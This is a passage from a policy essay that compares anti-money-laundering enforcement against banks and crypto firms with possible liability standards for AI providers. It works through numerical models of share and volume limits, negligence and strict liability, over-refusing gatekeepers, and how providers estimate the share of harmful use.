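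The amounts in the second column aren't strictly comparable. HSBC's penalty also covered hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions that broke American sanctions, and Binance's trades with Iran were sanctions violations, which don't necessarily involve money laundering.

HSBC's American bank put Mexico in its lowest category of money-laundering risk. From 2006 to 2010, it failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican bank, where drug traffickers deposited cash. The drug proceeds came to about 0.13% of those transfers. That share was about 36 times TD's, but the two banks' penalties were almost the same size.

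Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, received the largest penalty of the four. It had never filed a suspicious activity report in the United States, and one of its compliance staff joked about advertising to people who found it hard to launder drug money. It had made more than $1.6 billion in profit from American users. The penalty's size therefore makes more sense as a response to profit and deliberate evasion than to the sums traded with Iran. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

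The case against NatWest, a British bank, is the nearest to a penalty based on volume. Fowler Oldfield, a Bradford gold dealer, told the bank to expect sales of £15 million a year. It deposited £365 million in about five years, including about £264 million in cash, some of which arrived at one branch in bin bags. NatWest's software wrongly recorded some of the cash as cheques, which it treated as less risky. The bank pleaded guilty to breaking the rules on monitoring customers, and the judge reduced its fine by a third for the plea. English sentencing guidelines for corporate money laundering normally start from the amount laundered, or from what the company saved by neglecting its controls if that is higher. Fowler Oldfield was one of millions of customers, so its share of NatWest's business was tiny.

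Some penalties don't concern laundering or even the programme. In July 2026 Swedbank agreed to pay New York's financial regulator $50 million for withholding information, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). In August FinCEN fined the broker UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, after an earlier action that cost it $14.5 million. American penalties seem to depend mostly on how long a failure lasted, what managers knew, how much they profited and how they behaved once regulators asked questions.

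### Where legitimate use counts: Section 311

Section 311 of the Patriot Act gives more weight to the mix of good and bad uses. It lets the Treasury declare a foreign financial institution, or a class of transactions, to be "of primary money laundering concern" if it has reasonable grounds, even without a conviction. The Treasury can then order American banks to collect more information about the institution or transactions, or to stop holding accounts that involve them.

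When the Treasury imposes such measures on an institution, it considers any information it thinks relevant. FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026) lists three factors: how much people use the institution for laundering, how much they use it for legitimate business, and whether the measures would guard against financial crime. The law sets no percentage for any of them.

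FinCEN applied these factors to Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. People across Cambodia used its payment codes in hotels, restaurants and supermarkets. But when FinCEN (2025) proposed a ban, it reported that Huione had received at least $4 billion in illicit cryptocurrency between August 2021 and January 2025, out of at least $49 billion in total cryptocurrency transactions since 2021. That suggests an illicit share of about 8%. The true share could be higher or lower, since both totals are minimums and leave out ordinary currency, which FinCEN mostly couldn't see.

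In October 2025, FinCEN banned American institutions from holding accounts for Huione, even though Huione would easily pass a test of whether most of its business was lawful. FinCEN decided that the laundering risk outweighed the benefits. Its *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025) relies on several facts that the 8% doesn't capture. Huione ran an online market where scam operators could buy electric batons and electronic shackles to control their workers. It also advertised its own digital currency as "unfreezable" and admitted that its ability to check customers was "seriously insufficient".

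FinCEN also considered how severe the harm was. It traced only $37.6 million to North Korean hackers, less than 0.1% of the $49 billion, but put their thefts first in its analysis because the stolen money helps pay for nuclear weapons and missiles.

Cutting Huione off from dollars would also barely affect lawful trade, because it handled so little of the region's payments. The same ban on a bank as large as TD would disrupt millions of honest customers, even if its illicit share were also 8%. A large volume of legitimate use can therefore protect a big institution from this remedy, whatever its illicit share.

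Huione's response shows how easily a banned business can change its name. In June 2026 FinCEN proposed extending the ban to H-Pay, which had taken over Huione Pay's headquarters and put up its own signs. When H-Pay ran into trouble, customers found a note on its door about a "Huione Deferred Payment Plan".

In 2023 FinCEN proposed using Section 311 on cryptocurrency mixers, which combine many users' money so that outsiders can't tell whose is whose. FinCEN (2023) reported that illicit sources supplied 10% of the $11.5 billion that mixers processed in 2021, and 24% of the $7.8 billion in 2022. The illicit volume therefore rose by about 63%, from $1.15 billion to $1.87 billion, while the share more than doubled.

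The illicit share rose mainly because other deposits fell. If those deposits had stayed at their 2021 level, the illicit share in 2022 would have been about 15%. FinCEN attributed the fall in total use to the Treasury's sanctions on two mixers. A crackdown can thus raise a service's illicit share by scaring away lawful users.

FinCEN recognised that people under repressive governments have good reasons to use mixers. It couldn't say how much mixing was legitimate, because mixers hide the information needed to tell, but it concluded that the risks were serious enough to propose a rule anyway. FinCEN (2026) withdrew the proposal in October as part of the Trump administration's deregulation.

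One of the sanctioned mixers was Tornado Cash, software that runs on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2022 the Treasury said that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion, which was roughly all the money that had ever passed through it. The analytics firm Elliptic traced about $1.5 billion, or around a fifth of that total, to crime. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, after a federal appeals court ruled that the department had no power to sanction software that nobody could own or control.

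Prosecutors had meanwhile charged two of the founders. In August 2025 a jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. It couldn't agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, so prosecutors could retry him on those. The offence he was convicted of includes transmitting money that the defendant knows comes from crime, however small a share of the total that money is. The share can still affect a jury's view of what the founders were trying to build. If only a fifth of the money was criminal, the defence can say that most users wanted privacy, while prosecutors can point out that few honest businesses have a criminal share that high.

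### Over-reporting, closed accounts and cost

Critics of the American system argue that judging banks by their controls has made them worry too much about looking careful. A bank risks a heavy penalty if it fails to report a launderer but very little if it reports an honest customer. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023.

In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, published a survey of 19 institutions that had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of the reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate applied to all the reports, investigators followed up on about one alert in 600. But an investigator can use a report without contacting the bank, so the survey probably understates how useful the reports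 are.

Higher fines can make this worse, according to a model by the economist Előd Takáts. In it, the government can't read every report carefully, so it relies on banks to pick out the suspicious cases. When the fine for missing a launderer is too high, a bank reports almost everything, and its reports no longer help the government tell the cases apart. Takáts compares this to crying wolf and recommends lowering fines or charging banks a fee for each report.

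Investigators do use the reports. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020 that more than 72% of personnel at six federal law enforcement agencies had used them or other Bank Secrecy Act filings between 2015 and 2018. Combining reports can also reveal patterns that no single bank could see. In September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, FinCEN linked 33,904 reports to cryptocurrency investment scams run by overseas centres. The reports described $12.7 billion in suspicious activity, not proven losses.

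Banks can also avoid risk by closing the accounts of whole groups of customers, such as charities working in war zones or firms that send migrants' wages home. In a 2018 report, the Government Accountability Office estimated from a survey that 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. Some of those customers were probably launderers, so the figure doesn't show how many closures were mistakes. Regulators say banks should judge customers individually, but a $1,000 investigation may not be worthwhile for an account that earns the bank $200 a year.

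A customer who loses an account often doesn't know why. In September 2026 regulators clarified that a bank may tell a customer that a closure could relate to suspected fraud, as long as it doesn't reveal that a report exists. In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to act against banks that close accounts because of customers' political or religious beliefs or lawful business activities. The order may deter some unfair closures, but it doesn't reduce the cost of investigating risky customers.

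Compliance costs weigh more heavily on small banks. In a sample of 11 banks, the Government Accountability Office found that anti-money-laundering work took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Software, training and a compliance officer cost money even when a bank has few customers.

The amount of crime these controls prevent is harder to measure. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that governments seize less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. The researcher Ronald Pol argued in 2020 that AML policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs over a hundred times more than it recovers. Defenders of the policy reply that seizure figures leave out criminals who gave up, smuggled cash instead or paid launderers a larger cut.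 This is reasonable, but nobody has a good estimate of how much laundering there would be without the controls. The critics have shown that seizures are small, but that is weaker evidence about how much crime the controls prevent.

### A higher bar for enforcement

FinCEN has accepted some of this criticism. It describes the existing approach as a "check-the-box" exercise (FinCEN, 2026), and in April 2026 it proposed rules that would let banks spend more on high-risk customers and less on low-risk ones. Under the proposal, once a bank had properly established a programme, regulators could take certain actions against it only for the most serious failures to carry the programme out. The proposal would not make it harder to act against a bank that never properly established one, according to Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026).

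In July the Federal Reserve proposed a similar policy of concentrating on "significant or systemic" failures. These rules were still proposals in late October. They probably would not have protected TD even if they had been in force earlier, because leaving 92% of transaction volume unmonitored for six years is a systemic failure in any ordinary sense. They would help a bank whose software missed one launderer for a few weeks.

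Other changes reduce what the government and banks have to know about customers. In August 2026 FinCEN made permanent a March 2025 exemption that spares American companies from reporting their owners to it. In November it proposed to stop requiring banks to identify a company's owners again each time the company opens an account, though Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) notes that banks could still ask for extra information. FinCEN says investment advisers, who were due to start running AML programmes in 2026, now have until 2028.

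### What carries over to AI providers

The 92% figure may be the most useful idea to borrow from banking, because it measures how much activity the company left unmonitored rather than how much was criminal. An AI provider could calculate the share of its requests that were checked by any misuse detector much more easily than the share that were harmful. If Provider B, the very large provider, checked only 8% of its requests for fraud, it would be in much the same position as TD, however low its known share of harmful requests.

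Coverage doesn't show whether the checks work. B could run a useless detector on every request and report 100% coverage. Banks have to arrange independent tests of their programmes for this reason. An AI provider could similarly hire outsiders to attempt fraud and record how often they succeed, which would give an estimate of its safeguard failure rate for the kinds of fraud they tried.

The principle that controls should match the risk also applies to AI developers, so the harmful share matters even under a duty based on controls. Provider A, the small one, blocks 99% of attempted misuse, but 30% of the requests it serves are harmful. A regulator could reasonably tell A that a business attracting so many criminals needs more than ordinary refusals, just as a bank on a smuggling route needs more than ordinary monitoring.

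TD's daily fine would be harder to copy. At $500,000 a day, a provider without working controls would owe $15 million for a 30-day month. B would pay 1.5 cents for each of its billion requests, and A would pay $300 for each of its 50,000. A legislature could base the daily maximum on a company's revenue, but it would have to decide how much of a large technology company's revenue to count.

The banking approach depends on knowing who the customer is. A bank can compare a jeweller's deposits with the size of his shop, but an AI provider may know only a user's email address and payment card, and many people use free services without giving either. Checking everyone's identity would make misuse easier to trace, but it would also deter people who want private advice about an illness or an abusive husband. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may have no account with the developer, so the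 developer has nothing to monitor after the download.

Payments are also easier to compare than conversations. Every payment has an amount, a date, a sender and a recipient, while a request to a model can be about anything. The request "Write a message from a bank asking a customer to confirm a payment" could come from a fraudster or a real bank. A detector would often need the rest of the conversation to tell which, and even that might not reveal what the user did with the text.

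Finally, banks have FinCEN to report to, and federal law protects them from lawsuits by the customers they report. FinCEN can connect reports from different banks, as it did with the scam centres. American law specifies where online services report child sexual abuse material, but AI providers have no equivalent system for reporting suspected misuse in general. If a legislature required such reports without funding an agency to read them, AI providers would file many defensive reports, as banks do, but nobody would carry out the investigations that make some of the banks' reports worthwhile.

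## Predicting how providers would respond to each standard

AI providers would adapt to a misuse standard in their own interest, as banks do when they file defensive reports. They could meet some limits on share or volume without protecting anyone. A simple mathematical model with invented numbers helps predict their responses.

### The break-even share

Suppose people use a service N times in a month, and a share s of those uses is harmful. Each harmful use causes h dollars of harm, and each lawful use is worth b dollars to society.

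total benefit = N × (1 − s) × b

total harm = N × s × h

The service does as much harm as good when these are equal. N cancels out, which leaves the break-even share:

s = b / (b + h)

If a lawful use is worth $1 and a harmful one does $1 of harm, the service does more good than harm as long as less than half of its uses are harmful. If a harmful use instead does $10,000 of harm, the service breaks even when 1 in 10,001 uses is harmful, or about 0.01%.

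No single limit on the share of harmful uses can suit both services whose misuse does little harm and services whose misuse does a lot. A 1% limit, for example, would ban a service where 2% of uses are harmful and each harmful use does $1 of harm, even though every 1,000 uses do $980 of good and only $20 of harm. The same limit would allow a service where 0.5% of uses are harmful but each does $10,000 of harm, so that every 1,000 uses do $995 of good and $50,000 of harm.

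A provider can pass the break-even test without having done enough, because it might still be able to prevent half the remaining harm for a few dollars. A service that fails the test might need a better filter rather than being shut down.

The benefit should also be measured by what the service adds beyond the alternatives. Arrow, Ayres and colleagues made this point to the Supreme Court in *Grokster* (*Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioners*). People could lawfully use file-sharing software to copy the Bible, but dozens of websites already offered the text free, so the software added little. Harm that would have happened anyway should be discounted in a similar way.

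### A cap on volume

Suppose the law allows each provider 1,000 harmful uses a month. That is 0.1% of uses for a service with one million uses a month, but only 0.0001% for one with a billion. If people attempt misuse in 0.1% of requests to both, the smaller service can comply with no protections. The larger one faces a million attempts and has to stop 99.9% of them.

A volume standard seems to punish size, since a thousand services with a million uses each could lawfully serve a million harmful requests between them, while a single service with the same total use could not.

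The best defence of the cap is that a large provider can spread the cost of safeguards over more users. A detector that costs $10 million to build adds one cent per use at a billion uses and $10 per use at a million. But only fixed costs shrink in this way. Staff who review suspicious accounts cost about as much per account at a large company, and the number of lawful users whom a detector wrongly blocks grows with traffic. A large provider may also train better detectors because it has more data, so it is reasonable to expect more of it. But giving every provider the same cap requires failure rates to fall in exact proportion to size, and there is no reason to expect that.

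A cap on volume also ignores severity, since 1,000 harmful uses could do $1,000 of harm or $10 million. And any fixed limit, on share or volume, gives providers no reason to improve once they meet it. Arrow and colleagues criticised the lower courts' rule in *Grokster* for this reason. If a company is completely immune once its product has enough lawful uses, it won't discourage unlawful ones, even when doing so would cost little.

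### Meeting a limit without preventing harm

The easiest way to game a limit on share is to add harmless traffic. Provider A serves 15,000 harmful requests out of 50,000, or 30%. It could lower that share to 1% by adding 1.45 million harmless requests, for a total of 1.5 million, without reducing the harmful ones. At a tenth of a cent each, the added requests would cost $1,450 a month.

An auditor might notice if A's own computers sent the extra requests. But A could instead give away a spelling checker that sends a request whenever someone finishes a sentence. Those requests would be real and mildly useful, but they would not help the victims of the other 15,000. A legislature could measure the share of revenue instead, but then misuse of a free service would not be counted.

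A provider might be able to meet a cap on the volume of harmful use by splitting into smaller companies, but not by adding harmless traffic. Provider B serves 100,000 harmful requests out of a billion. If it split into 100 companies with 10 million requests each, each could meet a cap of 1,000 harmful requests, but together they would still serve 100,000.

The law could respond by counting all companies with the same owner as one. Van Loo (2020) argues in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* that American law on consumer protection, the environment and other matters requires large companies to police the third parties they deal with, so the common view that firms can escape liability for third parties by outsourcing or creating subsidiaries is incomplete. Independent resellers are a harder case. If B licensed its model to 100 of them, counting all their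 customers' misuse against B would hold it responsible for accounts it may not be able to see.

Splitting a company can also lower its share of harmful requests. Suppose 60,000 of B's harmful requests come through a computer security tool that handles 10 million requests. If B moves the tool to a separate company, B's share falls from 0.01% to 0.004%, though the same people are sending the same requests. The tool's share is 0.6%, so it would still be under a 1% limit.

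A provider can meet either kind of limit by turning away lawful customers who resemble criminals. Suppose B receives a million requests a month from people who say they are security researchers, and 2% of these requests come from impostors who want to break into computers. If B bans the whole group, it blocks 20,000 harmful requests, a fifth of its total, along with 980,000 lawful ones. B's share and volume of harmful use would both fall. But if each lawful request is worth $1 and each harmful one does $10 of harm, the ban prevents $200,000 of harm and destroys $980,000 of benefit.

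Finally, a provider could report less harmful use by examining fewer requests. If B examined a tenth of its one billion requests and found 10,000 harmful ones, it might divide these by the full billion and report a share of 0.001%, a tenth of the true share. Ramakrishnan warns that tort liability in general discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. A numerical limit adds to this problem because the provider's own count may decide whether it is liable. An outside auditor who chose the sample could at least prevent B from dividing by the wrong total.

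### Paying for all the harm, or only for carelessness

Instead of setting a threshold for harmful use, the law could make providers pay for all the harm their users do, say $100 per harmful request. Adding harmless traffic wouldn't change the total owed, and neither would splitting a provider into smaller companies, unless those companies were too poor to pay. Each harmful request a provider prevented would save it $100, however few remained. A provider could still gain by not monitoring for misuse if its records were the only way for victims to show which model a criminal had used.

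Under negligence, a provider pays only if it failed to take a precaution that was worth taking. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A defendant is negligent if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

Judge Posner's question in *Aimster*, whether preventing infringement would be disproportionately costly, is similar.

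Suppose a detector costs $2 million a month and stops half of all harmful requests. For B, it would stop 50,000 of them, preventing $5 million of harm. If it also wrongly blocked 0.1% of lawful requests, worth $1 each, its total cost would be about $3 million, so B would be negligent not to use it. If it wrongly blocked 1%, the total cost would be about $12 million, and B would be right not to use it. For A, the same detector would prevent only $750,000 of harm, less than its price.

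The four standards therefore demand quite different things of the two companies:

| Standard | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Share no higher than 1% | Must stop about 98% of the harmful requests it serves, or add harmless traffic | Already complies |
| Volume no higher than 1,000 a month | Must stop 93% of them | Must stop 99% of them |
| Pay $100 per harmful request | Owes $30 per request served | Owes one cent per request served |
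| Negligence | Needn't buy the detector | Must buy the detector |

Provider A might still be negligent for offering its service at all, because each month its 35,000 lawful requests produce $35,000 of benefit and its harmful requests cause $1.5 million of harm.

Once B has the detector, it has taken due care and owes nothing more under a negligence rule, but it still serves 50,000 harmful requests a month, which do $5 million of harm. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, shows how the same rule affects taxi fares. Careful drivers don't pay for the pedestrians they injure, so fares leave out that cost and people take too many taxis. If drivers had to pay for every injury, fares would rise and people would take fewer rides. B's price similarly leaves out its remaining harm, which averages half a cent across all its requests. If B's traffic doubles, the harm doubles to $10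 million a month at no cost to B.

A cap on volume also restrains activity, but it stops growth even when users would gladly pay the extra half cent.

Shavell also shows that strict liability has a matching weakness. If drivers pay for every injury to a careful pedestrian, pedestrians have no reason to walk less on dangerous roads. He proves that no liability rule based on care and harm can give both sides the right incentives, so the choice depends on whose activity is more important to control. Most people can't avoid much fraud by using email less, which favours making the provider pay. A company that leaves a known security hole open could have protected itself, but a court could reduce or refuse damages to a careless victim.

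Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that strict liability also has the advantage of encouraging precautions that a court would struggle to assess. For example, a construction firm might replace an old crane whose faults no plaintiff could easily prove. When an AI provider trains a model, it makes many choices that are similarly hard for a court to assess.

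American courts generally impose strict liability on a dangerous activity only if it is also uncommon. A single company's activity can count as common if it is pervasive in a community, as gas pipelines are. Shavell objects that dangerous activities do more total harm when they are common, and he finds no other country with this requirement. If courts applied it to AI, a provider would become safer from strict liability as more people used its model, which is the reverse of a volume test. Ramakrishnan adds that courts have mostly refused to apply this kind of liability to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. A legislature that wanted providers to pay for all misuse would probably have to say so in a statute.

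### Gatekeepers who refuse too much

In *Gatekeepers*, Reinier Kraakman (1986) asks when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they could have prevented but didn't commit or mainly profit from. Accountants whose clients commit fraud are one example. Such gatekeepers have a conflict of interest, because the clients they are supposed to watch also pay them. Tuch (2017) points out in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* that they may also care more about escaping liability than about stopping wrongdoing.

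A gatekeeper can also be too strict. Metallica sued Yale in 2000 because students were using its network to copy music through Napster, and Yale immediately blocked Napster. Hamdani (2002) uses this example in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* to argue against making internet providers pay for all the harm their users do. The students got most of the value of what they sent and received, so Yale lost little by blocking it but could have lost a lot in a lawsuit.

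B would have the same reason to ban its security researchers. At ten cents per request, the researchers would bring B $100,000 a month, but at $10 of harm per harmful request, B would owe $200,000. It would drop them even though their lawful work is worth $980,000. Some economists reply that competition solves this because customers will move to a provider that refuses less. Hamdani thinks competition solves it only partly, because bargaining over what a provider may block costs too much.

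One of his remedies is to reduce the penalty. If B receives a tenth of the value of each lawful request and pays for a tenth of the harm, it owes $20,000 and keeps the researchers as customers. But he says this works only for companies that lose money whenever they block something, such as an auction site that takes a percentage of every sale. A chatbot company that charges a flat subscription loses very little when its model refuses a request.

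Reduced penalties also weaken a provider's incentive to adopt safeguards. B would pay the full $2 million for its detector, but with a penalty of $10 for each $100 of harm, the detector would save it only $500,000. Negligence, another of Hamdani's remedies, avoids this problem because a court weighs all the harm and all the benefit, but the court's task is much harder because it has to estimate both.

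Higher prices could also increase the share of harmful use. A provider that has to pay for misuse will charge its customers more, and criminals who profit heavily from the service may be the most willing to pay. Hamdani (2003) warns in *Gatekeeper Liability* that this may drive out only the law-abiding clients. If A raised its price and lost half its lawful requests but none of its harmful ones, its harmful share would rise from 30% to 46% while its harmful volume stayed the same.

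The law can also give wrongly blocked customers a way to get the block reversed. Arrow and colleagues describe how the Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects internet providers that remove material in good faith. The providers have to tell the customer about the removal, and restore the material in about ten business days unless the copyright owner has obtained a court order.

Evidence from other industries is mixed on whether liability deters useful products. Ramakrishnan thinks it has probably driven some vaccines off the market. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) cites a study of medical devices by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, which found that high liability discouraged innovation, but that on average this effect was smaller than the effect of extra demand for new technology from buyers who wanted to protect themselves. Neither example involves a product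 that strangers misuse on purpose, so they are a weak guide to AI.

### Who can prevent misuse most cheaply?

Economists often want liability to fall on the "least-cost avoider", the person or company that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*, Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute argues that the user usually fits that description. He was criticising a US Senate bill that would make AI providers liable when users broke securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A brokerage has its own compliance staff, and even an amateur investor can buy legal advice about one planned trade, whereas a provider would have to guard against every possible violation by any user.

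The economist Tyler Cowen makes a broader version of the argument in Marginal Revolution's *AI and economic liability*. He thinks full liability for everything a model writes would probably bankrupt its provider, and he notes that nobody holds an email company responsible when bank robbers use email to plan a robbery.

Solowey's argument is strongest for users who want to obey the law. A fraudster could easily prevent his own fraud, but he doesn't want to. Suing him is enough if he is easy to find and can pay damages, but many online criminals are hard to find and can't pay. Spier and Van Loo therefore favour more liability for platforms, which can monitor their users automatically. They add that many victims aren't the platforms' customers, so platforms have little commercial reason to protect them.

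However, being able to detect misuse isn't always enough. A telephone company could catch more crank callers by studying everyone's calling patterns, but Arrow and colleagues think the loss of privacy and the interference with ordinary calls would outweigh the benefit. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack into a crypto wallet. The provider could have prevented the theft only by refusing to teach a useful skill. Deliberate misuse is also harder to design against than carelessness, because a criminal whose request fails can reword it.

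Who can most easily prevent the harm depends on the type of misuse. A provider that runs its own service can easily notice one account mass-producing parcel-fee scam messages. It can't tell much from a single polite email about an invoice, but the recipient can check the invoice with one phone call. Cowen himself accepts that partial liability might make sense where a simple fix would stop a model from producing something harmful.

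Another argument for liability applies regardless of who can prevent harm most cheaply. A shop may be unable to make its delivery drivers more careful, but it decides what to charge for delivery and how often the vans go out. Arrow and colleagues think the shop should pay at least part of the cost of accidents, so that it considers them when making those decisions. The ten signatories of their brief included Shavell, as well as William Landes and Douglas Lichtman, who had already applied economics to the problem in *Indirect Liability for Copyright Infringement* (2003). An AI provider similarly decides what to charge and which models to release. Cowen's bankruptcy argument is weaker against making providers pay for part of the harm than against full liability.

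### Firms too poor to pay

Liability for a disaster deters a company less when the damages exceed what the company owns. Friedman (2025) argues in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that an AI model could help someone cause more destruction than Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage.

In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets chooses among three safety programmes, and a disaster would do $200 billion of harm. If the developer is strictly liable, its expected payment is the chance of disaster multiplied by $5 billion, the most it can lose.

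| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Developer's expected payment | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but the basic one is cheapest for the developer. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better because a developer that takes enough care can hope to pay no damages. His own numbers only partly support this. If courts accepted the advanced programme as due care, the developer would choose it, since $50 million is less than $60 million. But if they required the comprehensive one, the developer would do better to keep the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. He concludes that liability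 isn't enough and governments also need to regulate developers before anything goes wrong.

Friedman would make the other leading AI companies pay whatever the responsible company couldn't. Each would contribute according to its riskiness, estimated from figures such as the computing power it uses and its revenue from AI. This would give the companies a reason to watch one another. But those figures measure size, which a company can't reduce by being more careful, so the formula would also need to measure safeguards. Limits on the share or volume of harmful use wouldn't help here, because a single harmful use could cause the disaster.

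### When misusers go elsewhere

People blocked by one provider may try another. Suppose B's detector stops 50,000 harmful requests a month, and the people behind 40,000 of them turn to Provider C, which has a million lawful requests and no protections. B's share and volume both fall by half, while C's share rises from zero to 3.8%. The total number of harmful requests falls only from 100,000 to 90,000.

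This also changes the result of the Hand formula. The detector now prevents $1 million of harm at a cost of $3 million, so B could argue that it isn't worth the money. It would be worth it only if fewer than 40% of the blocked requests succeeded elsewhere. But if courts accepted this argument from every provider, none would need a detector as long as some rival lacked one. It makes more sense to impose the same duty on C, which would also exceed both a 1% limit on share and a 1,000-request cap on volume.

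That doesn't work if the misusers switch to an open-weight model on their own computers, where nobody counts their requests. In April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that Chinese open models would match the hacking abilities of his company's newest model within a year and a half, according to an interview that Ramakrishnan cites. The US government's cybersecurity agency has said that adversaries will often get security tools whether or not anyone publishes them.

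Even so, a delay can be valuable. Anthropic gave one powerful model to selected organisations, including some that run critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. If defenders use that time to repair their systems, criminals who later get an equally capable open model will find fewer weaknesses to exploit.

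## Estimating the share of AI use that is harmful

The comparisons of Provider A and Provider B assumed that both keep perfect records. A real provider has to estimate its share of harmful use, usually from a sample. Statisticians call the result a prevalence estimate, and producing one takes seven steps:

1. Choose a unit, such as a message, a conversation, an account or an agent task (a job that an AI agent carries out in many steps).
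2. Define what makes a unit harmful.
3. Decide which units belong in the total.
4. Draw a random sample of them.
5. Have people or an AI model label each sampled unit as harmful or harmless.
6. Correct for labelling mistakes.
7. Report a range as well as a single figure.

### Units, definitions and totals

Suppose a service has 1,000 accounts, and in one month each account has 20 conversations of five requests each. Ten of the accounts belong to fraudsters, who each use two of their conversations for fraud and make three harmful requests in each.

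| Unit | Harmful | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Conversation | 20 | 20,000 | 0.1% |
| Request | 60 | 100,000 | 0.06% |

The fraud is the same in every row, but a provider facing a limit of 0.5% would much rather count requests than accounts. Real figures also vary with the unit counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

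The share of accounts that are harmful also depends on the period measured. Someone who attempts one fraud a year appears as a harmful user in only one of 52 weekly counts, but in every annual count. Counting requests can understate harmful use by agents, because a fraudster can tell an agent to write to 5,000 people with a single request. The file survey in *Grokster* had a similar problem, since it counted the files on offer although infringement depended on downloads.

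Defining "harmful" is harder than choosing a unit. Providers mostly count breaches of their own rules. Those counts can include lawful requests, such as requests for erotic stories, and miss crimes that look like ordinary work. When reviewers can't tell whether a request comes from a fraudster or an honest customer, it is better to let them answer "unclear" than to make them guess. If they label 960,000 requests and find 96 harmful and 200 unclear, the share is between 0.01% and 0.03%, and a larger sample wouldn't narrow that range.

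The share depends just as much on which requests the total includes. Of the 50,000 requests Provider A serves, 30% are harmful. If A also includes the 1,485,000 harmful requests it refused in the total, the share falls to just under 1%. If a critic counts every harmful request, including those A refused, 98% of the requests A receives are harmful. All three figures are correct, so a statute that refers to the "share of harmful requests" without defining the total would leave a court to choose among them.

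### Why an accurate detector can mislead

The obvious way to estimate the share is to run an automated detector on everything and count what it flags. A detector's sensitivity is the proportion of harmful items it flags, and its specificity is the proportion of harmless items it does not flag. Suppose B, whose true share of harmful use is 0.01%, has a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity.

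| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmless requests | 999,900 | 998,900,100 | 999,900,000 |
| All requests | 1,089,900 | 998,910,100 | 1,000,000,000 |

The detector flags about 0.11% of requests, eleven times the true share, and only about 8% of the flags are correct. It wrongly flags only one harmless request in 1,000, but B has almost 10,000 harmless requests for every harmful one. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

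The same detector would work well for A. It would flag 13,500 harmful requests and 35 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its flags would be correct. A high share is therefore much easier to establish than a low one, which is a problem for a large provider that wants to prove its share is tiny.

Epidemiologists correct for these mistakes with the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after two researchers who published it in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by noting that the flagged share has two parts, the harmful items that the test catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

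flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For B, this is (0.0010899 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0001, the correct 0.01%. But B has to know its detector's specificity almost perfectly. Suppose the detector flags the same 0.10899% of requests, but B's estimate of the specificity is off by 0.01 percentage points.

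| Specificity that B assumes | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| 99.89% | −0.001% |
| 99.90% (true value) | 0.010% |
| 99.91% | 0.021% |

A slight error in one direction doubles the estimate, and the same error in the other direction produces an impossible negative share. An error in sensitivity matters much less. If B believed that the detector caught 80% of harmful requests when it actually caught 90%, its estimate would rise only to 0.011%.

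To measure specificity, B would run the detector on requests that careful reviewers had already found harmless. With 10,000 such requests, the margin of error would be about 0.06 percentage points, six times the share B is trying to estimate. To estimate the share to within a fifth of its true value, B would need about 12 million requests.

Edwards and colleagues give a real example with a much more common condition. Of 225 pregnant women in a survey in East Africa, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with almost no HIV or with far more than 5.3%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which the researchers estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

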